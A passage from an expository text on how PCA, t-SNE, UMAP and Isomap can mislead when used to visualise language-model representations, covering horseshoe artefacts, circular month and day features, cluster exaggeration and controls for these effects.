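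If the items are ordered along a line instead, the plot is an arch. For example, four politicians, ordered from left to right, might vote on three bills that each divide them at a different point.

| Politician | Votes | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

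A and D have the same second coordinate, although they disagree on every bill. These politicians differ only in how far left or right they are, so it would be a mistake to read the second component as an issue that unites the two extremes. The arch appears because the squared distance between two politicians is the number of bills on which they disagree. Neighbours are at distance 1, so on a straight line A and D would be at distance 3, but they are at distance √3, or about 1.73.

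Diaconis and colleagues found such arches, or horseshoes, in real votes. They compared 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls and obtained two horseshoes, one for each party. They explained the shape with a model in which members sit along a line and each bill splits the line at a random point. For one group of members, with positions t from 0 to 1, the first two components are approximately

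sin(3.67(t − ½)) and cos(6.39(t − ½))

The sine peaks shortly before each end of the line, so the most extreme members are not quite the most extreme on the first component, and one has to follow the curve to recover their order. Although the horseshoes' bend held no information about politics, the order of members along the curve did, since it mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member was.

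### Random walks and phantom oscillations

Even a random process can produce these curves. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied a point that moves in random steps. In a space with many dimensions, the steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points on the walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The politicians' votes have the same property.

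They proved that for a long walk of n steps, the k-th component at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and its share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates each follow a sine wave. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

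Researchers who used PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training noticed that two components held most of the variance. Two components also hold most of the variance in a random walk. In two image-recognition models, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the components' variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Like a random walk, the residual stream is a running sum, so a PCA plot of one token's vector across the layers could show an arch even if the layers' outputs were unrelated.

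*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), which Dyer and Kording discuss, reports a similar result from neuroscience. When signals are smooth in time, or are shifted copies of one another, PCA produces oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the effect of shifts in a blog post, using 1,000 copies of one random list of numbers, each shifted by a random amount. The components were sine and cosine waves. The covariance between two positions in the list depends only on their separation, so the argument about the months applies here too.

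### Symmetry in word co-occurrence

Language models learn from text, so the similarities that produce their circles and arches may come from how often words appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out this explanation for word vectors of the word2vec type. The dot product of two such vectors approximates

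log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other. The value is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as months or years, this quantity depends only on how far apart the two are in time. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount changes nothing.

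On Wikipedia, the association between two months or two years fell off roughly exponentially with their separation. Their theory then predicts the whole curve. If we measure time so that the year has length 2, and σ sets how slowly the association declines, the n-th pair of waves has a variance proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

With σ = 1, which corresponds to six months, the second pair of components has 27% of the variance of the first. Slow waves therefore appear in the first components, and the months form a circle with smaller ripples in later components. For years, which have a beginning and an end, the predicted shape is an open curve whose projections are Lissajous curves.

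They tested these predictions on word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and on the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted shapes matched the observed ones well in both. For the word vectors, the theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. The theory also predicted slowly varying patterns across a map of 48 US states, which appeared in both models and in a text embedder.

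The exceptions show that ambiguous words, tokenization and uneven coverage in the training text can also affect a PCA plot. The word vector for "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the components. The problem disappeared in Gemma, where the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Gemma splits years into digits, so years with the same last digits had similar vectors. Gemma's first component for the states mostly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers omitted it from their plots. The curve for years in the Wikipedia vectors had kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles.

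To test whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute the months' positions to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

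Under the theory, a linear probe can recover the year from vectors that lie along a curve, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves as the probe uses more components. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that the years lie along a straight line.

Like Nava and Wyart's account of hierarchies, this derivation covers word vectors, and the case for extending it to language models is that the shapes match. The derivation makes a circle of months in a PCA plot unsurprising, so the plot alone is weak evidence about whether the model uses the circle to compute anything.

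### Controls for smoothness

A reader of the blog post *The purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test as a safeguard. One shuffles the data many times to break up its correlations, runs PCA on each shuffled copy and checks whether the real eigenvalues are larger than those of the shuffled copies. This rules out data with no structure, but a random walk would still pass, because shuffling destroys its smoothness.

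A better control keeps the smoothness and removes any other structure the researcher claims to have found. For a path through time or layers, researchers can simulate random walks with the same number and lengths of steps. For ordered concepts, they can generate random vectors whose average similarity decreases with distance apart in the order at the same rate as in the model. If these controls produce an equally clear arch or circle, the real plot is evidence only that similarity changes smoothly. Departures from the simulated curve, such as the kinks at the world wars, are then more informative than the curve.

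Measuring distances in the full space also helps. If the months form a closed loop, December should be about as close to January as June is to July. The two ends of a horseshoe can look close in the plot but be far apart in the original vectors. Another check is to compute the components from some inputs and see whether new inputs land where the claimed shape predicts.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the shape. For that, researchers have to change the vectors and watch the output.

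### The circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in one group's plot, and the months formed a circle in another's.

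The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues chose the components that showed the circle most clearly. Choosing this way makes it easier to find a shape by chance, so they also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on whether a plane of the data could be split into simpler one-dimensional parts. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28.

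To see whether models use the circles, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle in a plot doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it.

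For Llama and Mistral, they took the activation at the token for the starting day, kept its first five principal components and trained a linear probe to map these onto a circle. They then moved the point on the circle from, say, Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The effect disappeared after about layer 15, by which point the models had copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

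The probe was trained to produce a circle, so the roundness of its output is weak evidence. The changes in the models' answers are much stronger evidence, because they show that two dimensions carry nearly all the information about the day that the task needs. Engels and colleagues also moved the point inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the model encodes the day as an angle.

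The researchers also intervened in the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. This worked slightly less well than using the trained probe, shifting the difference between two answers' logits to −2.01 instead of −2.58. But when they used the same plane and probe in layer 6, the plane still gave −2.32, while the probe gave 0.03. The plane therefore seems to be part of the model and not just a product of the data used to train the probe.

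They also projected phrases such as "very late on Monday" onto components computed from the plain names of the days. These phrases landed between Monday and Tuesday, as they would on a continuous circle of time. Smooth similarity might also produce this result, but the result shows that the arrangement extends to inputs that were not used to compute the components.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the Mistral features again in three dimensions, after scaling every vector to length one to remove most of the variation in strength. The days and months still looked like circles from above, but from the side both loops bent up and down along the third component. The two-dimensional plots left out this bending, so distances along the drawn circles didn't match distances along the actual loops.

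The ripples in Karkada and colleagues' theory probably explain the bends. Twelve months are enough to include waves that repeat several times a year, and unless those waves have zero variance, the loop must leave the plane of the circle. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends may also be useful, because they let later layers extract more properties of the month with a linear map. On a perfect circle, any linear function rises and falls once a year, so it can separate summer from winter but can't separate March, June, September and December from the other months. Adding a wave that repeats four times a year makes this possible. Separately, they relate cosine similarity to distance along such curves.

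The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that a flat circle is enough for adding days and months, but another task might use the bends.

### Variance and importance

A model can also rely heavily on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to output both without error on new lists, using the same kind of linear classifier on the same layer for each.

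Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no sign of the hard one, which was in later components. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network had learned a much simpler task than it had. The two properties could matter equally to the output because a classifier can use a low-variance direction just as well by giving it larger weights.

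The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance. The networks learned the easy property first, and its variance kept growing long after they had mastered it. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also represent a hard property in several equally good ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance due to the four relevant entries and also trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

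They found similar biases in transformers, where properties that the model had to output earlier in a sequence accounted for more of the variance. Some combinations of architecture, training algorithm and task weakened or even reversed the biases, so no fixed rule can correct for them. These were small, controlled experiments, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a large language model.

The bias also affects scores that compare whole models. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs. A network that computed both properties scored as very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. In another test, networks trained on the same hard tasks scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks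 with the same inputs, even though the easy-task networks couldn't solve the hard tasks.

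## t-SNE and UMAP

PCA placed "queen" and "roi" at the same point because it kept only the direction with the most variance. Neighbour embeddings are instead designed to keep near neighbours close together on the page, even if this distorts longer distances. The two most common are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Their maps of language-model vectors often show clusters separated by empty space. The clusters can reflect real groups, but the width of a gap in the map does not reliably indicate its width in the original space.

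### How t-SNE draws a map

The method, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), starts from the distance between every pair of vectors. This is usually the Euclidean distance, though cosine is also possible. t-SNE then turns each point's distances into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

This is the probability of choosing j when drawing a neighbour for i at random, with a strong preference for close points. Each point has its own bandwidth σ_i, which controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user picks the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, and the program adjusts each σ_i until that point's probabilities have this perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. It can be read as an effective number of neighbours. For example, equal probabilities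 for 30 points give a perplexity of 30.

For example, suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 2, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368 and 0.135, so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Their perplexity is 1.79, or slightly fewer than two effective neighbours.

The two directions can disagree, because j may be the nearest neighbour of i without the reverse being true. t-SNE therefore averages them, and divides by the number of points n so that all pairs together add up to one:

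p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

In the map, where point i has the position y_i, similarity follows a different formula:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential above. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a two-dimensional map has too little room for points at medium distances. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, 99.9% of them lie more than half a radius from the centre, but in a flat disc only 75% do. The heavy tail lets t-SNE place points at medium distances further out. If we ignore the denominators and match exp(−d²) with 1/(1 + D²), a pair at distance d in the data belongs at distance D = √(exp(d²) − 1) in the map. Distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 then become 0.53, 1.31 and 7.32.

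Finally, t-SNE moves the map points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities:

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair that is close in the data but far apart in the map, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, adds 0.046 to this sum. The opposite error, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, adds −0.0005 and raises the sum only indirectly, by leaving less probability for other pairs. t-SNE therefore penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points close together.

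The gradient tells the program how to move each point:

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

Each pair of points acts like a spring that pulls the two together when p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushes them apart when p_ij is smaller. The original version started from random positions near the origin and multiplied every p_ij by 4 for the first 50 steps. This "early exaggeration" makes groups contract into tight clumps, which can then move past one another. The final map depends on the starting positions because C has many local minima.

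t-SNE can also use stronger attraction at the end of a run. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) plotted a million handwritten digits and multiplied the p_ij by 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps. This shrank the clusters and widened the gaps between them, although the data were the same.

### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but its calculation resembles that of t-SNE. UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and gives neighbour j the weight

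w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d_ij is the distance and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP adjusts σ_i until the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 3.9 for the default of k = 15. Points outside the k nearest get no weight. If i and j give each other different weights a and b, the pair gets a + b − ab.

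UMAP then compares these weights w_ij with similarities v_ij in the map, using a cross-entropy:

−Σ [w_ij log v_ij + (1 − w_ij) log(1 − v_ij)]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Unlike in t-SNE, the similarities do not have to add up to one, so each pair counts separately.

Computing the repulsion between all pairs of points would take too long, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls a point towards a neighbour, it also pushes the point away from a small number m of randomly chosen points (*Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, 2020). *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) calculates that, for n points with k neighbours each, this leaves only about m log(k)/n of the repulsion in UMAP's stated objective. With m = 5, k = 15 and n = 10,000, that is about 0.2%. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich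 and Hamprecht (2021) conclude that UMAP's optimisation targets similarities that encode only which points are near neighbours, not the weights derived from its theory. They attribute UMAP's success to the balance of attraction and repulsion that the sampling happens to create. So the topological theory is not a good reason to trust a UMAP map more than a t-SNE map.

### Assumptions about distance

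Both methods assume that the input distance is right for near neighbours. If a few dominant coordinates decide which vectors count as neighbours, the map will reflect those coordinates. Rotating the vectors or scaling them uniformly doesn't change the map, since each σ_i adapts to the scale, so maps of the residual stream in an RMSNorm model don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Maps of attention keys do depend on such a choice, because stretching the keys along one direction can change their neighbours.

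They also assume that every point should have a similar number of neighbours. McInnes and colleagues explicitly treat the data as evenly spread over a manifold, and change the local unit of distance where the points look sparse. As a result, a map discards differences in density. If two identical clusters are far apart and one is made ten times wider, its bandwidths also become ten times larger. Its neighbour probabilities stay the same, so nothing in t-SNE causes it to be drawn any bigger.

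The third assumption is that large distances matter little. With 2σ² = 1, the exponential exp(−d²/2σ²) is about 10⁻⁴³ at distance 10 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ at distance 20. Both are effectively zero, so the clusters in a map can end up in almost any arrangement.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Adding the same constant C to all squared distances multiplies every exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, just as a constant added to all logits cancels in the softmax. The perplexity doesn't change either, so t-SNE finds the same bandwidths and tries to reproduce the same similarities.

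| Squared distances | Distances | Neighbour probabilities (2σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.41 | 0.731 and 0.269 |
| 101 and 102 | 10.05 and 10.10 | 0.731 and 0.269 |

In the first row, the second neighbour is 41% further away than the first. In the second row, it is only 0.5% further away.

Real vectors can have such distances. If each point has a new axis of its own and a coordinate of √(C/2) on that axis, any two points differ on two of the new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. Random noise has nearly the same effect in high dimensions. Independent noise with variance s² in every coordinate adds about 2Ds² to each squared distance in D dimensions. For D = 4,096, the amount typically varies by only about 2% from pair to pair.

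Similarly, adding a constant to all the distances, rather than to their squares, leaves UMAP's weights unchanged because they depend on d_ij − ρ_i.

### Exaggerated clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build their theorems on this invariance. They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b). The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all points, and 1 means perfect clusters. If squared distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, the score is 0.29. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.005 but doesn't change the t-SNE map.

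Bergam and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example. For any dataset with clusters and any fraction ε, there is an "impostor" dataset with ε times the silhouette score and the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. They built an impostor for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from that of the real data. The impostor's UMAP map also showed the same clusters as the real data's, but in different positions.

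Another theorem concerns data whose points are all nearly the same distance apart. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from n points, there are two such datasets, one producing each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by as little as one likes, say 1%. With 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of this size produced very different maps.

The clusters that the map exaggerates are real, though weak when measured by distance. An impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so the map's neighbours are as correct as they were for the original data. The construction with extra axes also keeps the original coordinates, so projecting onto them would show the old clusters in full. The theorem shows that we cannot infer from the map how much further apart the groups are than the points within them.

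t-SNE can also produce clusters from nothing. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this and that the settings can strongly affect the picture. McInnes and colleagues show it for UMAP with points drawn evenly from a cube. With few neighbours per point, UMAP treated random clumps in the sample as fine structure.

### One added point, and outliers

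When distances are nearly equal, adding a single point can also distort a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

As with hubs, two noisy points are at a squared distance of about 2Ds² from each other, but each is at a squared distance of only about Ds² from the centre. The added point, at the centre, is therefore about 30% closer to every point than any of the others are, and it takes much of their neighbour probability. The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, where the nearest neighbour gets all the probability, but similar damage occurred in experiments at ordinary settings and with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, though several could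 still distort its clusters.

They repeated the attack on text, using RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, each an average of several articles and a cluster centre, could halve the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the topic clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers within them.

This tolerance of outliers can also hide them. Every point's similarities add up to at least 1/2n, so t-SNE places even the most remote vector near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large map, the gap between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the legitimate ones, while PCA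 kept most of them apart. A token with massive activations would similarly dominate a PCA plot but could look ordinary in a t-SNE map.

### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Earlier theorems show that t-SNE finds clusters when they exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the points of a well-separated cluster contract towards one another during early exaggeration. This result does not rule out that different clusters contract onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out by following the centre of each cluster and showing that the centres stay apart.

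Their conditions use a typical squared distance b for each cluster and a tolerance γ:

- No two points in a cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point has more than half of its cluster within b.
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger b.
- No cluster is much smaller than the average.

With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, squared distances between clusters must be at least 1.92 times b. The theorem then guarantees that, with high probability, the distance between any two points in the same cluster ends up at most half the distance from either one to any point outside the cluster.

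For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions with variance 1 in each direction, t-SNE is guaranteed to separate the clusters if their centres are about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each cluster has a radius of about √d. In 4,096 dimensions, the required separation is therefore about 8 and the radius about 64, so t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. A separation of Δ adds Δ² to squared distances of about 2d, and at the required separation this share shrinks toward zero as d grows. The guarantee therefore covers data in which all distances are nearly equal. t-SNE can find real clusters under high-dimensional noise because it is insensitive to a constant added to all squared distances, but the same insensitivity makes weak clusters look strong.

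Both sets of theorems can be true because they concern opposite inferences. Arora and colleagues start from clusters in the data and predict the map, but someone reading a map has to infer the data from it, which their guarantee doesn't justify. Even when a group in the map matches a real cluster, that cluster may not have its own location in the data. Arora and colleagues prove that t-SNE can separate out the narrower of two Gaussian clouds with the same centre.

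### Starting positions and the overall layout

Many people prefer UMAP because they believe it preserves the large-scale arrangement of the data better than t-SNE does. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) traced this belief to a difference in software defaults. An influential comparison had started t-SNE from random positions, but UMAP from a rough layout computed from the neighbour graph using Laplacian eigenmaps. Kobak and Linderman ran both methods with both kinds of start on the same three datasets, which contained 320,000 to 820,000 cells each.

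| Method and start | Agreement with original distances | Agreement between repeated maps |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| UMAP, random | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The entries are correlations averaged over the three datasets. The second column compares distances in the data with distances in the map, and the third compares maps of random subsamples with the map of the full data. Initialization affected the correlations much more than the choice of method did. Even with a good initialization, distances in the map agreed only moderately with distances in the data.

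They also drw 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with tears, but both produced a circle from an informative start. A neighbour embedding can therefore destroy a real loop, including any that months, weekdays or other concepts might form in a language model. Conversely, if t-SNE starts from PCA and shows a circle or an arch, the shape may be left over from the PCA plot, along with any artefacts in it.

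### Maps of language models

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder can hold many thousands of directions, or features, and researchers use maps to browse them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges features in a hierarchy of neighbourhood maps so that users can move from broad families of concepts to single features. Mistakes in the map do limited harm because users can read the description of each feature. The tool is also meant to help people find rare or disconnected features, and a method that hides outliers would be a bad choice for that purpose.

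*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies UMAP to the feature directions of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and describes this use as exploratory and qualitative. The paper also proposes comparing the maps of models trained on different datasets to see how extra training data reorganises the features. This comparison is riskier because even two runs on the same features can produce different layouts. Comparing the cosines between features would avoid the problem.

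A stronger claim is that features with related meanings occupy the same region of the space. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Concepts* that two well-known earlier studies had noticed such neighbourhoods in UMAP maps. They tested the idea in the original space. They ran Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents and, from about 16,000 features in layer 12, grouped those that tended to be active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, without using the features' directions. A t-SNE map coloured by group showed one region for code and mathematics and another for English prose.

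They also ran two checks that did not use the map. First, they grouped the features a second time, by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with randomly shuffled labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on held-out features. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random Gaussian directions.

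These checks establish that direction and use are related, as Li and colleagues claimed, but not that the regions have gaps between them. Both tests would succeed just as well if features shifted gradually from code to prose. The numbers of standard deviations are also huge partly because chance agreement varies very little among 16,000 features.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses t-SNE to map feature activations rather than feature directions. The maps show tokens from exam questions run through Pythia-160m, coloured by subject, by question and by part of speech. The paper infers from them that one part of its new autoencoder captures meaning and context, while older autoencoders capture mainly syntax. One can test such an inference without a map by counting how often a token's nearest neighbours in the original space share its subject or its part of speech.

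Ning and colleagues recorded what each attention layer and each MLP layer in the middle of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B adds to the residual stream. The two kinds of output occupied separate regions in UMAP maps, and did so again each time the maps were rerun. They also separated in PCA plots, which is better evidence because projecting onto a plane can shrink distances but never increase them, so a gap in the plot is also a gap in the original space. However, the PCA plots show vectors averaged over 64 or 128 texts, so the individual vectors might still overlap. The UMAP maps show individual vectors, so the two results together make the separation plausible. A linear classifier tested on new texts would settle whether the individual vectors are separate.

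Their appendix reports that some LLaMA maps had a few remote points that squeezed all the others into a small area, and a day of adjusting the settings did not get rid of them. In one map, the remote points included the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" and 134 vertical bars from another text. The full stop and the bars almost coincided on the map, but the cosine between the full stop and one of the bars was about 0.08. Evidently, two points can appear close together on the map because both are unlike everything else, even when they are also unlike each other.

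Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because they thought it preserved global relationships better. Kobak and Linderman's results don't support that reason, though the choice probably made little difference to the main finding.

### Checking a map

The online guide *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* calls t-SNE maps "tempting to misread". One precaution is to draw several maps with different random seeds, starting positions and perplexities. According to *Preserving global structure*, in the documentation for the t-SNE program openTSNE, low perplexity favours local structure and high perplexity favours global structure. A group of points that stands apart at only one setting is weak evidence of a real cluster. But stability across settings is not sufficient, because an impostor dataset gives the same maps as the original at every perplexity.

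Baselines show how much structure the method creates by itself. One can generate Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and map them with the same settings. If these also form islands, the islands in the real map are weak evidence of gaps between groups of the original vectors. Shuffling the labels, as Li and colleagues did, tests whether the labels are related to the vectors' positions, but not whether there are gaps.

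One can also test directly for a gap between two islands by computing their centres in the original space from half of the vectors, then projecting the other half onto the line through those centres. Two separate peaks in the projected values are evidence of a real gap, even if high-dimensional noise makes the silhouette score small. A single broad peak suggests that the map has split a continuous cloud. The projected vectors must not be the ones used to compute the centres, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, one can find a direction that separates almost any two groups of the vectors used to choose it.

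Neighbourhood precision and recall measure how far one can trust closeness in a map. Precision is the share of a point's neighbours in the map that are also its neighbours in the original space. Recall is the share of its original neighbours that are still neighbours in the map. If a point has 10 original neighbours and 20 map neighbours, and 8 are in both lists, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. Precision is low when the map puts unrelated points together, like the full stop and the vertical bars, and recall is low when it separates neighbours. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method that draws data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbours in almost all datasets, so perfect scores are not a realistic goal. These scores can't detect exaggerated gaps, because they don't measure how far apart the points are.

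When expected groups are missing from a map, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) suggests checking the neighbour weights before drawing the map. It defines precision as the share of a point's total weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall as a measure of how many of the points with that label it is connected to. Larger neighbourhoods tend to lower precision because they bring in points with other labels. If both scores are good but the map shows no groups, the drawing step is at fault. If precision is poor at every setting, the distances do not reflect the labels, and redrawing the map will not help.

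## Manifolds and distance along them

t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours together and largely discard long distances. Other methods try to recover the long distances too, by measuring them along the shape on which the points lie. Suppose the twelve months sit evenly on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from January to July has length 2, while the way around the circle has length 3.14. The longer figure is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold.

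These methods rely on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that data with many coordinates lie on or near a smooth shape with far fewer dimensions. A 64-by-64-pixel photograph has 4,096 brightness values, but photographs of one face from different angles and under different lighting vary in only a few quantities. For a language model, the hypothesis can concern all the vectors in a layer or only those that express one concept, such as the year, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

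### How Isomap measures distance

The best-known method is Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. It has three steps:

1. Connect each point to its neighbours, either all points within a fixed radius or the K nearest ones. The length of each connection, or edge, is the Euclidean distance between its two points.
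2. For every pair of points, find the shortest route through this graph and add up the lengths of its edges. The total is the estimated geodesic distance.
3. Apply classical scaling, the relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances, to draw a map.

The standard example for manifold methods is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Points on adjacent turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap unrolls the sheet, which PCA can't do. Researchers who only want the distances can stop after Isomap's second step.

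Tenenbaum and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true geodesic distances as the number of points grows. The number of points needed depends on how sharply the manifold bends and how close its separate parts come to each other. With too few points, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, or the user has to enlarge the neighbourhoods until they link points across the gaps between those parts.

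The method also assumes that Euclidean distance is accurate between neighbours. If the inner product is wrong, the edge lengths are wrong, and adding them up doesn't correct the error. For example, stretching one coordinate of a circle of months keeps the months in order but makes their spacing uneven.

Noise also distorts distances in high dimensions, because it adds a nearly constant amount to every squared distance. If neighbouring points are 1 apart and noise adds 3 to each squared distance, each step has a measured length of √(1 + 3) = 2. Ten steps along a straight stretch then add up to 20, while a single edge across the same stretch measures √(100 + 3), or about 10.1. Shortest paths therefore use long edges wherever the graph has them.

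### One false edge

Suppose 21 points lie along a curve shaped like an almost closed horseshoe. Consecutive points are 1 apart, and the two ends are 1.5 apart. If the graph connects points within 1.2 of each other, it connects only consecutive points, and the distance along the graph between the ends is correctly 20. If the radius is 1.6 instead, the graph gains one edge, between the ends. The distance between them along the graph drops from 20 to 1.5, and 55 of the 210 distances between pairs become too short. Isomap would then draw a closed loop. Connecting each point to its two nearest neighbours would add the same false edge, because each end is the other's second-nearest neighbour.

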